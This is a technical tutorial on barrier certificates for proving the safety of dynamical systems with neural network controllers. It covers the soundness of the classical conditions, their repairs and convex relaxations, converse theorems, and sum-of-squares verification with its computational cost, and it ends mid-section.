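# Learning barrier certificates for systems with neural network controllers

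## Safety, neural controllers and barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function that proves that a dynamical system, such as a vehicle or a chemical reactor, never reaches an unsafe state. It assigns each state a number that is zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive in every unsafe state, and the system's motion can never raise that number from zero or below to above zero. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed these functions as a way to verify safety without computing which states the system reaches. Researchers have since applied barrier certificates to systems with neural network controllers, and they also train neural networks to serve as the certificates.

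### Dynamical systems and what it means for them to be safe

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that determines how the system moves next, such as the position and speed of a cart on a rail. A dynamical system is a rule for how the state changes. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. In discrete time the rule is x⁺ = f(x), where x⁺ is the state one step later. A trajectory is the path that a system follows from a given starting state.

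A hybrid system combines continuous and discrete dynamics. It has several modes, each with its own differential equation, and it can jump between them. A room with a thermostat has one mode with the heater on and another with the heater off. The guard of a jump is the set of states in which the jump can happen (for example, the temperature has fallen to 18 degrees), and the reset gives the state just after the jump. The thermostat's reset leaves the temperature unchanged, while a bouncing ball's reset reverses the velocity.

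Most engineered systems also have an input u, which a controller sets as a function of the state, u = π(x). The physical part of the system, called the plant, follows ẋ = f(x, u). Substituting the controller gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which depends on x alone. A barrier certificate applies to the closed loop with one particular controller. Control barrier functions, a related tool, apply before a controller is chosen. They certify that a suitable controller exists, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

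The safety problem also specifies an initial set, which contains every state in which the system may start, and an unsafe set, which contains every state it must avoid. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set.

Safety over unbounded time is hard to establish by following trajectories. A simulation covers one starting state for a finite time, and the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Reachability tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 do better because they enclose all the states that the closed loop can reach, one time step after another. But the error of each step feeds into the next, and according to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated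 drug-delivery system, this confines such tools to finite horizons. In principle, a tool can still cover all later time if the enclosure at some step lies wholly inside an earlier one, but growing errors make this harder to achieve.

### A one-dimensional example

A simple example is the plant ẋ = x + u, whose state x is a single number. Without control (u = 0), the state grows like eᵗ, so from x = 0.5 it passes 2 after about 1.39 time units. The neural controller is u = −2·tanh(x), a network with one neuron and one output weight. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at x = 0. Initial states are those with |x| ≤ 0.5, and unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 2.

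The closed loop is ẋ = x − 2·tanh(x). Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so ẋ is roughly −x and the state shrinks. Further out, the plant term x keeps growing, while the controller term never exceeds 2 in magnitude. The two balance at |x| ≈ 1.915, and beyond that point the state diverges. A proof of safety therefore has to show that trajectories from the initial set stay in the region where the controller works.

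### The barrier conditions

The same problem arises in program loops. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and then adds 2 to it forever. Running the loop for any finite time cannot prove that i never equals 7. The property "i is even" proves this, since it holds at the start, each pass through the loop preserves it, and 7 is odd. An inductive invariant is a property that holds in all initial states and holds after a step whenever it held before. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, describe a barrier certificate as an inductive invariant in the form of a function B, where the property is B(x) ≤ 0.

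A differential equation has no "next state", so the preservation step needs another form. What replaces it is a condition on the edge of the region where B ≤ 0, and it uses the Lie derivative, ∇B(x)·f(x). Here ∇B is the vector of partial derivatives of B, and by the chain rule the product is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory through x. In their strict form, the conditions on a differentiable function B are:

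1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x (the initial-set condition);
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x (the unsafe-set condition);
3. ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 for every state x with B(x) = 0 (the derivative condition).

Kranzlmüller and colleagues state the conditions this way. Prajna and Jadbabaie required only ≤ 0 in the derivative condition, but this weaker version needs care. Some papers also reverse the signs so that B is positive on the safe side, including *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

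The three conditions imply safety, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts in the initial set and reaches an unsafe state. Then B is at most 0 at the start and positive at the end. Let t be the last moment before the end at which B is at most 0. Because B changes continuously along the trajectory, it equals 0 at t, and by the derivative condition it is falling there. So B is negative immediately after t, which contradicts the choice of t. The proof doesn't require a formula for the trajectory. Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues (2020), in *Pegasus*, count this as the main advantage of such invariants, since they can be checked directly from the differential equation without solving it.

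For the example, B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. It is at most 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 on the initial set and at least 4 − 1 = 3 on the unsafe set. It is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, and at both points its Lie derivative, 2x·(x − 2·tanh(x)), is 2 − 4·tanh(1) ≈ −1.05. All three conditions hold, so the closed loop is safe for all time.

The region B ≤ 0 is the interval from −1 to 1, twice as wide as it needs to be, since trajectories that start with |x| ≤ 0.5 never leave that smaller interval. This slack helps the search for a barrier certificate, which only has to separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones. The exact set of reachable states is the smallest invariant that contains the initial set, but Sogokon and colleagues note that it rarely has a simple algebraic description.

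In discrete time, the derivative condition is replaced by the requirement that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(f(x)) ≤ 0. This must hold over the whole region where B ≤ 0, not just at its boundary, because a single step can jump from the interior to the outside. Suppose the controller in the example reads the state only every h time units and holds its input constant in between. Then x⁺ = eʰx − 2(eʰ − 1)·tanh(x). With h = 0.1, the state x = 1 moves to about 0.945, the whole interval maps into itself, and B = x² − 1 remains valid. With h = 1.5, the state x = 0.69 moves to about −1.07, so B is no longer a valid certificate. The system is still safe, as the barrier x² − 1.2 proves. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a more general condition, which requires B to be low at the next step only after it has been low for K consecutive steps. The ordinary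 condition is the case K = 1.

For a hybrid system, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one function per mode. Each function meets the three conditions within its own mode. A fourth condition requires that if the old mode's function is at most 0 before a jump, the new mode's function is at most 0 after it.

### What neural networks change

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to every entry. The two activations that matter most here are tanh and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and they cause different difficulties.

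A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a ReLU network is linear on pieces of its input space, with a different formula on each piece. A ReLU controller similar to the one in the example is u = 2 − 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1). Its two neurons give three pieces, with u equal to 2 below x = −1, −2x between −1 and 1, and −2 above 1. Ren and colleagues note that a network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ pieces, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Real networks have far fewer, but a proof about the closed loop may still have to handle separately each piece that the region's boundary crosses.

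A tanh network is a single smooth function, but not a polynomial. The classical method for finding barrier certificates relies on polynomial algebra, so it cannot handle such a controller directly.

The example does not show any of this because its zero-level set, the set of states where B = 0, consists of two points. With two state variables the set is typically a curve, and with three a surface, and the derivative condition must hold at every point of it. More familiar checks cover only a network's behaviour around a given input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of neural safety certificates in which the input set is the entire state space and the verification problem must include the dynamics and the control policy as well as the certificate.

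The certificate can be a neural network too. Polynomials of manageable degree can represent only a limited range of shapes, whereas a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) uses networks partly because fixed polynomial templates failed on several of its benchmarks. The barrier conditions then contain a second network alongside the controller, and the choice of activation matters again. A ReLU network has kinks where ∇B does not exist, so Peruffo and colleagues used polynomial activations and, in one case, tanh.

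### Finding a candidate and proving it

Learning a barrier certificate involves finding a candidate function and then proving that it is a barrier certificate. Training reduces a penalty for violations at sampled states, so it produces only a candidate.

A small change to the example gives an invalid candidate, B(x) = x² − 3.8. It is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. At x = 1.9, just inside the region, the Lie derivative is about −0.05, so a test there finds no violation. But B is zero at x ≈ 1.949, beyond the point where the controller can keep the state from moving outward, and there the Lie derivative is about +0.11. The candidate is therefore invalid, although the system is still safe. Sogokon and colleagues show a less artificial case, in which numerical optimisation produced a polynomial whose region seems to enclose all trajectories, but zooming out shows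 states escaping through part of its boundary.

An example from Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, shows what the proof involves once there is more than one state variable. Their system asks a language model for candidates and then tries to prove them. For a plant with two state variables and a cosine in its equations, the model proposed a controller (a simple fraction, not a neural network) and a function that, with the signs used here, is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. Its zero-level set is the unit circle. A test at sampled states found no violation, which the authors treat as no guarantee at all. The Lie derivative is

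−2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (7/5 − x₁²/5)·x₁x₂ − (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)·x₂².

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms together are at most −1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at most 0.7. The last term is never positive. The sum is therefore at most −0.3 everywhere on the circle. Two of the system's four automatic solvers could not handle the cosine, a third needed bounds on the variables that the problem did not supply, and the fourth reached its 30-second limit. A language model produced the argument above on its third attempt, writing it in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically.

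Verifying a certificate often takes longer than computing it. Oumer and colleagues cite earlier work in which computing the certificates took about two minutes, while verification with the solver Z3 ran for up to six hours before timing out.

A check is sound if it never accepts an invalid certificate, and complete if it accepts every valid one. Testing at samples is unsound, as the example x² − 3.8 showed. Sound checks are often incomplete. For example, a check of B = x² − 1 might bound the two terms of its Lie derivative, 2x² − 4x·tanh(x), separately over an interval around x = 1. On the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, 2x² is at most 2.42 and 4x·tanh(x) is at least 2.57, so the derivative is negative throughout and the check accepts. On the wider interval from 0.8 to 1.2, the same method gives an upper bound of about 0.76, although the derivative stays below −0.8. The check must then reject a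 valid certificate or split the interval and try again.

Safety depends on soundness, because an unsound check can pass a system that crashes, whereas an incomplete one only rejects valid candidates and wastes computing time. The method of Peruffo and colleagues alternates training with a solver's search for violations. It is sound because the certificate is valid whenever the solver determines that no violation exists. They do not claim that it is complete, since the loop may run forever without producing a certificate, even for a safe system.

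## Which barrier conditions actually imply safety

The safety proof in the previous section needs the strict inequality in the derivative condition because it relies on B decreasing wherever B equals 0. If the derivative can also be 0 there, B can level off as a trajectory crosses the zero-level set and then keep rising.

### A flaw in the original theorem

Under Prajna and Jadbabaie's non-strict condition, which requires the Lie derivative of B to be ≤ 0 where B = 0, B can become positive along a trajectory, although they assert that it cannot. The system ẋ = 1 with initial state −1 and unsafe state 1 is a counterexample. The function B(x) = x³ is −1 at the initial state and 1 at the unsafe state. It is 0 only at x = 0, where its Lie derivative is 3x²·1 = 0. Every condition of the theorem holds, but the system reaches the unsafe state after 2 time units.

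The function B(x) = x describes the same region, x ≤ 0, but its Lie derivative is 1, so it correctly fails the condition. Cubing x makes the Lie derivative zero at the boundary x = 0, even though trajectories still cross it.

Peruffo and colleagues restate the 2004 theorem with the non-strict inequality and build their verifier on it. The verifier uses an SMT solver to search for a state where B = 0 and the Lie derivative is greater than 0. For x³ no such state exists, so the check would accept an invalid certificate. This probably did little harm in practice, because their training rewards negative derivatives near the zero-level set, and a trained network would be exactly flat there only by coincidence. But they claim soundness for every candidate, which requires the solver to search for a derivative greater than *or equal to* 0. Users of FOSSIL, a later tool from the same group, can check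 whether the formula their version sends to the solver does this.

The flaw in the non-strict condition had long been known. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) calls the condition unsound, citing an example in *Deductive Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Taly and Tiwari, 2009) and a remark in a 1980 paper by T. C. Gard. Liu also thanks Stefan Ratschan for pointing out that the inequality must be strict. Ratschan's *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) credits the definition to Prajna and Jadbabaie but states it with the strict inequality. Among papers on neural controllers, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses the strict form.

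### Two ways to repair it

The simplest fix is to require the strict inequality, which also gives some protection against modelling errors. If the zero-level set is closed and bounded, the derivative stays below a fixed negative number everywhere on it, so the certificate remains valid under any sufficiently small disturbance, as Liu notes.

However, the strict condition rejects some valid certificates. The system ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ moves every state around a circle centred on the origin, so a state that starts within distance 1 of the origin never reaches distance 2. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 2 proves this because it is constant along every trajectory. For the same reason, its Lie derivative is 0 everywhere, so it fails the strict condition. Every other choice of B fails too. If some B satisfied the strict condition, it would be 0 at some state between distances 1 and 2 from the origin.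 The trajectory through that state would enter the region B < 0 and never return to B = 0, which is impossible because every trajectory circles back to where it started.

The second repair keeps the non-strict inequality but also assumes that ∇B is non-zero wherever B = 0 and that f is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, f changes at most in proportion to the change in x. It relies on a classical theorem, quoted by Ren and colleagues, that for locally Lipschitz dynamics a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, f(x) lies in the tangent cone, the set of directions that do not point out of the set. Where B = 0 and ∇B is non-zero, the tangent cone consists of the directions v with ∇B(x)·v ≤ 0, so the non-strict condition is exactly what the theorem requires. The circular system passes, but x³ fails because its gradient vanishes at 0. To check the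 gradient assumption, a solver can also search for a state where B = 0 and ∇B = 0.

The Lipschitz assumption matters too. For ẋ = 2√|x| and B(x) = x, the gradient is 1 and the Lie derivative at x = 0 is 0. But one solution starting at −1 crosses the barrier at 0 after 1 time unit and reaches 1 after 2. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, so the equation has several solutions starting from 0. Peruffo and colleagues assume only that f is continuous, which allows such cases. Neural controllers with ReLU or tanh activations are Lipschitz, so a closed loop satisfies the assumption whenever its plant does.

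Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer compare the generality and speed of further sound rules for polynomial systems. ReLU barriers are not differentiable everywhere, so they need conditions on the tangent cone itself.

### Conditions that hold over the whole domain

The strict condition constrains the derivative of B only on the zero-level set, which moves whenever B changes, and this makes B hard to search for. If B₁ and B₂ both satisfy the condition, their average can be zero at states where neither of them is, and nothing constrains its derivative there. The set of valid certificates is therefore not convex in general, so convex optimisation cannot search it directly.

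Prajna and Jadbabaie instead require the Lie derivative to be at most 0 throughout the domain X, the set of states under analysis. Then B never increases along a trajectory, so safety follows without a strict inequality or any assumption about gradients. Each condition is now linear in B, so the average of two valid certificates is valid, and the search is convex.

This condition is strong because it constrains B even at states that no trajectory from the initial set visits. In the neural closed loop of the previous section, ẋ = x − 2·tanh(x), the state moves inwards only below |x| ≈ 1.915. On the domain |x| ≤ 2, a function that never increases along trajectories therefore cannot decrease in x between 0 and x ≈ 1.915 and cannot increase after that point, so its slope there must be 0. The point is a transcendental number, and a nonconstant polynomial with rational coefficients cannot have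 slope 0 at a transcendental number, so no such polynomial satisfies the condition. The polynomial x² − 1 does satisfy the strict condition on the zero-level set, where its derivative along trajectories is about −1.05.

*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) introduced the exponential condition, which relaxes this. It requires Ḃ ≤ λB throughout the domain, where Ḃ is the Lie derivative of B and λ is a fixed real number of either sign. For the proof, let b(t) be the value of B along a trajectory. The derivative of e^(−λt)·b(t) is e^(−λt)·(ḃ − λb), which is at most 0. Hence b(t) ≤ e^(λt)·b(0), and since b(0) ≤ 0, b(t) never becomes positive.

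Setting λ = 0 gives the previous condition. A negative λ lets B rise towards 0 inside the region, as long as it slows down on the way, which can make certificates much simpler. For ẋ = 1 − x on the whole line, with initial state 0 and unsafe states x ≥ 2, the linear function B = x − 1.5 satisfies the exponential condition with λ = −1. With λ = 0, a polynomial certificate must have degree at least 4, for example x⁴/4 − x³/3 − 1.

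The 2013 paper describes smaller values of λ as less conservative, which is true inside the region. Outside it, where B is positive, a negative λ requires B to shrink at a minimum rate, which can be harder to satisfy than requiring only that B not grow. The search is convex when λ is fixed. If λ is also unknown, the condition contains a product of unknowns and the search is no longer convex, so in practice one fixes λ, solves, and tries another value.

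No λ works for B = x² − 1 in the neural example. At x = 0, Ḃ is 0 and B is −1, so λ cannot be positive. At x = 2, Ḃ is about 0.29 and B is 3, so λ must be at least 0.09.

Letting the factor vary with the state solves this. The condition becomes Ḃ ≤ p(x)·B for some continuous function p. The proof is the same, with the integral of p along the trajectory replacing λt. In the example, p(x) = x² works. For positive x, the condition reduces to 3x − x³ ≤ 4·tanh(x), which follows from tanh(x) ≥ x − x³/3. The case of negative x follows by symmetry.

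In the special case with equality, Ḃ = p(x)·B for polynomials p and B, B is called a Darboux polynomial, and it keeps its sign along every trajectory. For ẋ = x − x³, the function x² − 1 is a Darboux polynomial with p(x) = −2x². The strict condition rejects it because its zero-level set consists of two equilibria. The exponential condition accepts it only for λ = −2, so a numerical search over λ could easily miss it. Verifying a Darboux polynomial only requires checking an algebraic identity, with no inequality to prove for the derivative. As with λ, the search for B is convex when p is fixed but not when it must also find p.

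*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) generalises in another direction, to Ḃ ≤ ψ(B), where ψ may be any real-analytic function for which solutions of θ̇ = ψ(θ) that start at or below 0 stay there. The paper adds the case ψ(B) = αB + βB² with α negative. Larger values of β admit more certificates, but a positive β makes the condition non-convex in B, and a negative β makes it stricter than the exponential condition. The underlying comparison principle bounds B by the solution of a one-dimensional differential equation. It extends to barriers with kinks, as in *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025).

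A vector barrier uses several functions B₁, …, Bₘ that satisfy Ḃᵢ ≤ aᵢ₁B₁ + … + aᵢₘBₘ for each i, where aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 whenever i ≠ j. If all the functions are at most 0 and Bᵢ reaches 0, the right-hand side of its inequality is at most 0, so Bᵢ is not increasing at that moment. The comparison principle turns this into a proof that all the functions stay at most 0. The region where they are all at most 0 is an intersection of the regions for each function, so it can have corners.

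For the system ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂, the functions B₁ = x₁ − 1 and B₂ = x₂ − 1 together satisfy the condition with coefficients −2 and 1, which proves that x₁ and x₂ both stay at or below 1. B₁ fails alone because it is 0 and rising at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The search for such functions is convex if one fixes in advance the coefficients and which function must be positive on the unsafe set. Dai and colleagues also give a way to combine two functions when neither is a barrier certificate by itself, even under their relaxed conditions.

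### Trajectories that leave the domain

Checks usually cover only a bounded domain X, often a box, so Prajna and Jadbabaie claim safety only for trajectories that stay in X. Peruffo and colleagues repeat the restriction. This restriction is easy to overlook, and it can make a proof worthless.

For example, in the circular system, let the domain be 0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and |x₂| ≤ 2, the initial state (0.6, 0.8) and the unsafe state (0.6, −0.8). The function B = −x₂ is −0.8 at the initial state and 0.8 at the unsafe state. Its Lie derivative is −x₁, which is at most −0.1 throughout the domain, so B satisfies even the strictest conditions above. But the trajectory runs anticlockwise out of the domain, passes through the left half-plane, re-enters the domain where x₂ is negative and reaches the unsafe state after about 4.43 time units.

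The remedy is to require B > 0 on the boundary of the domain as well as on the unsafe set. B remains at most 0 as long as a trajectory stays in the domain, so the trajectory cannot reach the boundary, where B is positive. This effectively treats leaving the domain as unsafe. The alternative is to prove separately that no trajectory leaves the domain.

A smaller domain can also make the other conditions easier to satisfy. In the neural example, x² − 1 failed the whole-domain conditions on |x| ≤ 2 because of states near the edge. On |x| ≤ 1.5, x² − 1 is positive on the boundary and its Lie derivative is never positive, so it proves safety with λ = 0, or with any other λ down to −0.74.

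### Steps and jumps

In discrete time, the basic condition that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(f(x)) ≤ 0 does not have this flaw. Safety follows by induction on the number of steps, and neither B nor f has to be continuous.

The implication is not convex in B, for the same reason as before. The counterpart of the exponential condition is B(f(x)) ≤ c·B(x) with a fixed c ≥ 0, which is linear in B. With c = 1, B cannot increase from one step to the next. With c < 1, B can increase where it is negative but must decrease where it is positive. Liu discusses conditions of this type and notes that the case c = 0, restricted to the region B ≤ 0, is the basic condition.

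The K-inductive condition of Alavi and colleagues requires the first K states of every trajectory to be low (B ≤ 0), and after any K consecutive low states it requires the next state to be low too. Consider x₁⁺ = x₂, x₂⁺ = x₁/2, with initial states |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states x₁ ≥ 2. The function B = x₁ − 1 fails the ordinary condition, because the state x₁ = 0, x₂ = 5 has B < 0 and the next state has B = 4. But the first two states of every trajectory are low, because x₁ and x₂ both start at or below 0.5. If any two consecutive states are low, then x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1 at the first, and two steps later x₁ is half its original value, at most 1/2. So B is valid with K = 2, although the region B ≤ 0 is not forward invariant.

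K-induction allows simpler barrier functions, but the formula to verify contains f applied K times. With a neural controller, that means K copies of the network.

*Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) goes further by using functions of pairs of states, which bound the states reachable from each state. In its example, the initial states 1, 3 and 5 all move to 0, and the unsafe states are 2 and 4. A barrier certificate has to change sign between each initial state and its unsafe neighbours, which no polynomial of degree 2 can do. The linear closure certificate T(x, y) = −y suffices.

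The 2004 flaw also affects hybrid systems, since an ordinary differential equation is a hybrid system with one mode and no jumps. Applying either repair within each mode removes the flaw. The jump condition is sound, but it is an implication, so Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a convex version. This version requires the new mode's function after the jump to be at most σ times the old mode's function before it, for a fixed σ ≥ 0.

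With σ = 0, every jump must land inside the region, even if it starts outside. With σ = 1, B may not increase at a jump. For a bouncing ball that keeps 80 percent of its speed at each bounce, take B = gh + v²/2 − E, where h is the height, v the velocity, g the acceleration due to gravity and E the largest initial energy per unit mass. Between bounces B is constant. At a bounce it changes from 0.5v² − E to 0.32v² − E, which satisfies the condition for σ = 1 but violates the one for σ = 0 at speeds where 0.32v² exceeds E.

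### When a safe system has a certificate

All these conditions are sufficient for safety, so a failed search proves nothing by itself. A converse theorem states when a certificate must exist.

In discrete time, every safe system has a barrier certificate if B may be any function. One such B is −1 on the reachable states and 1 elsewhere, but writing it down requires knowing the reachable set. Alavi and colleagues state the equivalence between safety and the existence of a certificate for every K, and they show that for monotone systems the certificate can be monotone too.

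In continuous time, the circular system is safe but has no strict certificate. Ratschan proves that a strict certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe when a disturbance of some fixed size ε may change its velocity at every moment. His theorem also assumes that f is smooth, that the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint, and that the set of safe states is bounded. Earlier converse theorems either required a regularity condition like those used in convex optimisation or applied only to a special class of vector fields.

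His construction starts from the set V of all states that the disturbed system can reach. Because V allows for disturbances, an undisturbed trajectory crosses its boundary at most once, and only inwards. Near the boundary, let B(x) be the time until the trajectory through x enters V, or minus the time since it entered. B falls at rate 1 along every trajectory. Robustness ensures that B is continuous, and a classical approximation theorem then gives an infinitely differentiable function whose derivative along trajectories is still negative.

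Liu proves a similar result differently. He shows that the closure of V attracts nearby trajectories and therefore has a Lyapunov function, a function that is 0 on the set and decreases along trajectories outside it. Subtracting a small constant from this function gives a barrier certificate that tolerates any disturbance smaller than the original one. Liu assumes only that f is locally Lipschitz, so his theorem covers ReLU controllers, which Ratschan's smoothness assumption excludes.

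Liu also found a gap in Ratschan's proof, which assumes without proof that the closure of V does not meet the unsafe set. For ẋ = −x with initial states |x| ≤ 0.1 and disturbances up to 0.2, V is the open interval from −0.2 to 0.2. If the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.2, the system is robustly safe, but the closure of V contains the unsafe points ±0.2. Liu makes the unproved condition an explicit assumption. In this example, a smaller disturbance bound, such as 0.1, would also avoid the problem.

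Ratschan's function satisfies each condition with a margin, so any function close enough to it in value and gradient is also a certificate. On a bounded domain, tanh networks and polynomials can approximate a smooth function and its gradient to any accuracy. A robustly safe system that meets his assumptions therefore has both a neural and a polynomial barrier certificate. The theorems do not bound the size of the network or the degree of the polynomial, and their constructions start from reachable sets that are hard to compute. Liu leaves open whether an algorithm could find a certificate for every robustly safe system.

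## Sum-of-squares proofs and their numerical error

Each barrier condition is an inequality that must hold at infinitely many states. If the plant, the sets and B are all polynomial, each condition reduces to showing that a certain polynomial is never negative. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming proves this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials, and it can search for B at the same time. The method is incomplete because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

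### From polynomials to matrices

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, work through the polynomial p = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴. The goal is to find a symmetric matrix Q, called the Gram matrix, such that p = zᵀQz, where z is the vector (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂). Matching coefficients gives Q₁₁ = 2, Q₂₂ = 5, Q₁₃ = 1 and Q₂₃ = 0. The term x₁²x₂² arises both as x₁² times x₂² and as the square of x₁x₂, so its coefficient requires only that 2Q₁₂ + Q₃₃ = −1. This leaves one degree of freedom. With t = Q₁₂, the rows of Q are (2, t, 1), (t, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −1 − 2t).

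The polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when some t makes Q positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. With t = 1, the last diagonal entry is −3, so v = (0, 0, 1) gives vᵀQv = −3 and Q is not positive semidefinite. With t = −3, Q is positive semidefinite, and factoring it gives p = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which efficient numerical solvers exist. If p contains unknown coefficients, such as those of B, they enter the equations linearly, so the solver finds B and its proof together. SOSTOOLS, a MATLAB toolbox, translates polynomial problems into semidefinite programs.

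### Multipliers

Barrier conditions need to hold only on certain sets. Suppose a set consists of the states where g(x) ≥ 0. To prove p ≥ 0 there, it is enough to find an SOS polynomial σ, called a multiplier, such that p − σg is SOS. Then p ≥ σg everywhere, and σg ≥ 0 on the set. If a condition needs to hold only where B(x) = 0, its multiplier μ may take either sign, because μB is zero there.

Take the system ẋ = −x with B = x² − 1, initial states |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2. Three identities prove the three conditions:

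- −B = 0.75 + (0.25 − x²), where the bracket is non-negative on the initial set;
- B = 3 + (x² − 4), where the bracket is non-negative on the unsafe set;
- −Ḃ = 2x² = 2 + 2(x² − 1), where the bracket is B and vanishes on the zero-level set.

Anyone can check the proof by expanding the brackets. The positive constants 0.75, 3 and 2 make the inequalities strict. An SOS decomposition alone proves only "≥ 0", so in practice one subtracts a small constant from p before decomposing it. Dai and colleagues use 0.00001 in one example.

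The third identity holds for every x, so it proves more than the strict condition requires. It implies Ḃ ≤ −2B everywhere, which is the exponential condition with factor −2. In general, a multiplier μ(x) for the zero-level set gives Ḃ ≤ −μ(x)·B, which is the previous section's condition with a state-dependent factor. If the proof also uses a multiplier for the domain, it proves the inequality only on the domain.

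### When B and its multiplier are both unknown

The multipliers for the initial and unsafe sets cause no difficulty, since the polynomials that describe these sets are known. The product σg is then linear in the unknown coefficients of σ. In the derivative condition, however, μ multiplies B, and both are unknown. If μ is a constant m and B = ax² − c, then for ẋ = −x

−Ḃ − μB = (2a − ma)x² + mc,

which contains the products ma and mc. A semidefinite program allows only linear terms. The problem is now bilinear, meaning that it is linear in B for a fixed μ and linear in μ for a fixed B, but not linear in both together. As with an unknown λ in the previous section, the search is no longer convex, so solvers cannot guarantee to find a solution that exists.

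The simplest solution is again to choose the factor, here μ, in advance. With m = 1 the expression above becomes ax² + c, and the search for a and c is a semidefinite program again, but it covers only certificates that work with the chosen μ. Fixing the factor is still normal practice. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026), which treats noisy systems, fixes the parameter that multiplies its unknown function and lets the solver choose a second parameter that multiplies no unknown.

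Alternation is more flexible. It fixes B and solves for the multiplier μ that gives the largest margin, then fixes μ and solves for a better B, and repeats. Each step is a convex problem. In exact arithmetic, no step reduces the margin, because the previous pair remains feasible. But the procedure needs a reasonable starting point, and it can stall at a pair that can't be improved by changing only B or only μ.

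Dai and colleagues use a variant for their condition Ḃ ≤ αB + βB². They first solve without the squared term and call the result B′. They then replace B² with B′·B, which is linear in B, and solve again. The new function satisfies Ḃ ≤ (α + βB′)·B. This condition again has the state-dependent form, so it implies safety even though B′ differs from B, and B′ need not be a certificate itself.

The squared term can allow a quadratic certificate where the exponential condition allows none. For the plant ẋ₁ = x₁² − 2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂² − 2x₂, Dai and colleagues prove that no quadratic B satisfies the exponential condition on the whole plane. The plant's quadratic terms put cubic terms into Ḃ, and a cubic is negative far out in some direction. With α = −1 and β = 2, the term 2B² has degree 4 and outweighs the cubic, and B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.04 is a certificate.

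### The size of the matrix

To prove that a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables is SOS, z in general contains every monomial of degree up to d. The Gram matrix then has C(n + d, d) rows, where C is the binomial coefficient:

| State variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| 8 | 45 | 165 | 495 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 10,626 |

The relevant degree is usually higher than that of B. For example, if B has degree 4 and the plant is cubic, Ḃ has degree 6. Each SOS multiplier also has its own Gram matrix.

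There is also one equation for each coefficient of the polynomial. At degree 6, that makes 3,003 equations for 8 variables and 230,230 for 20. A standard interior-point solver stores a matrix with one row and one column per equation. In double precision, this matrix takes about 72 megabytes for 8 variables and 424 gigabytes for 20, though sparse problems need less memory.

Adding variables makes this worse. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) treats the entries of an uncertain plant model as variables alongside the state. With n states and m inputs, there are n² + nm + 2n + m variables in total. For one input, going from two states to five raises the number of variables from 11 to 41 and the number of rows in the degree-6 Gram matrix from 364 to 13,244. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, this direct formulation was intractable beyond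 two states, even with TSSOS, which exploits sparsity.

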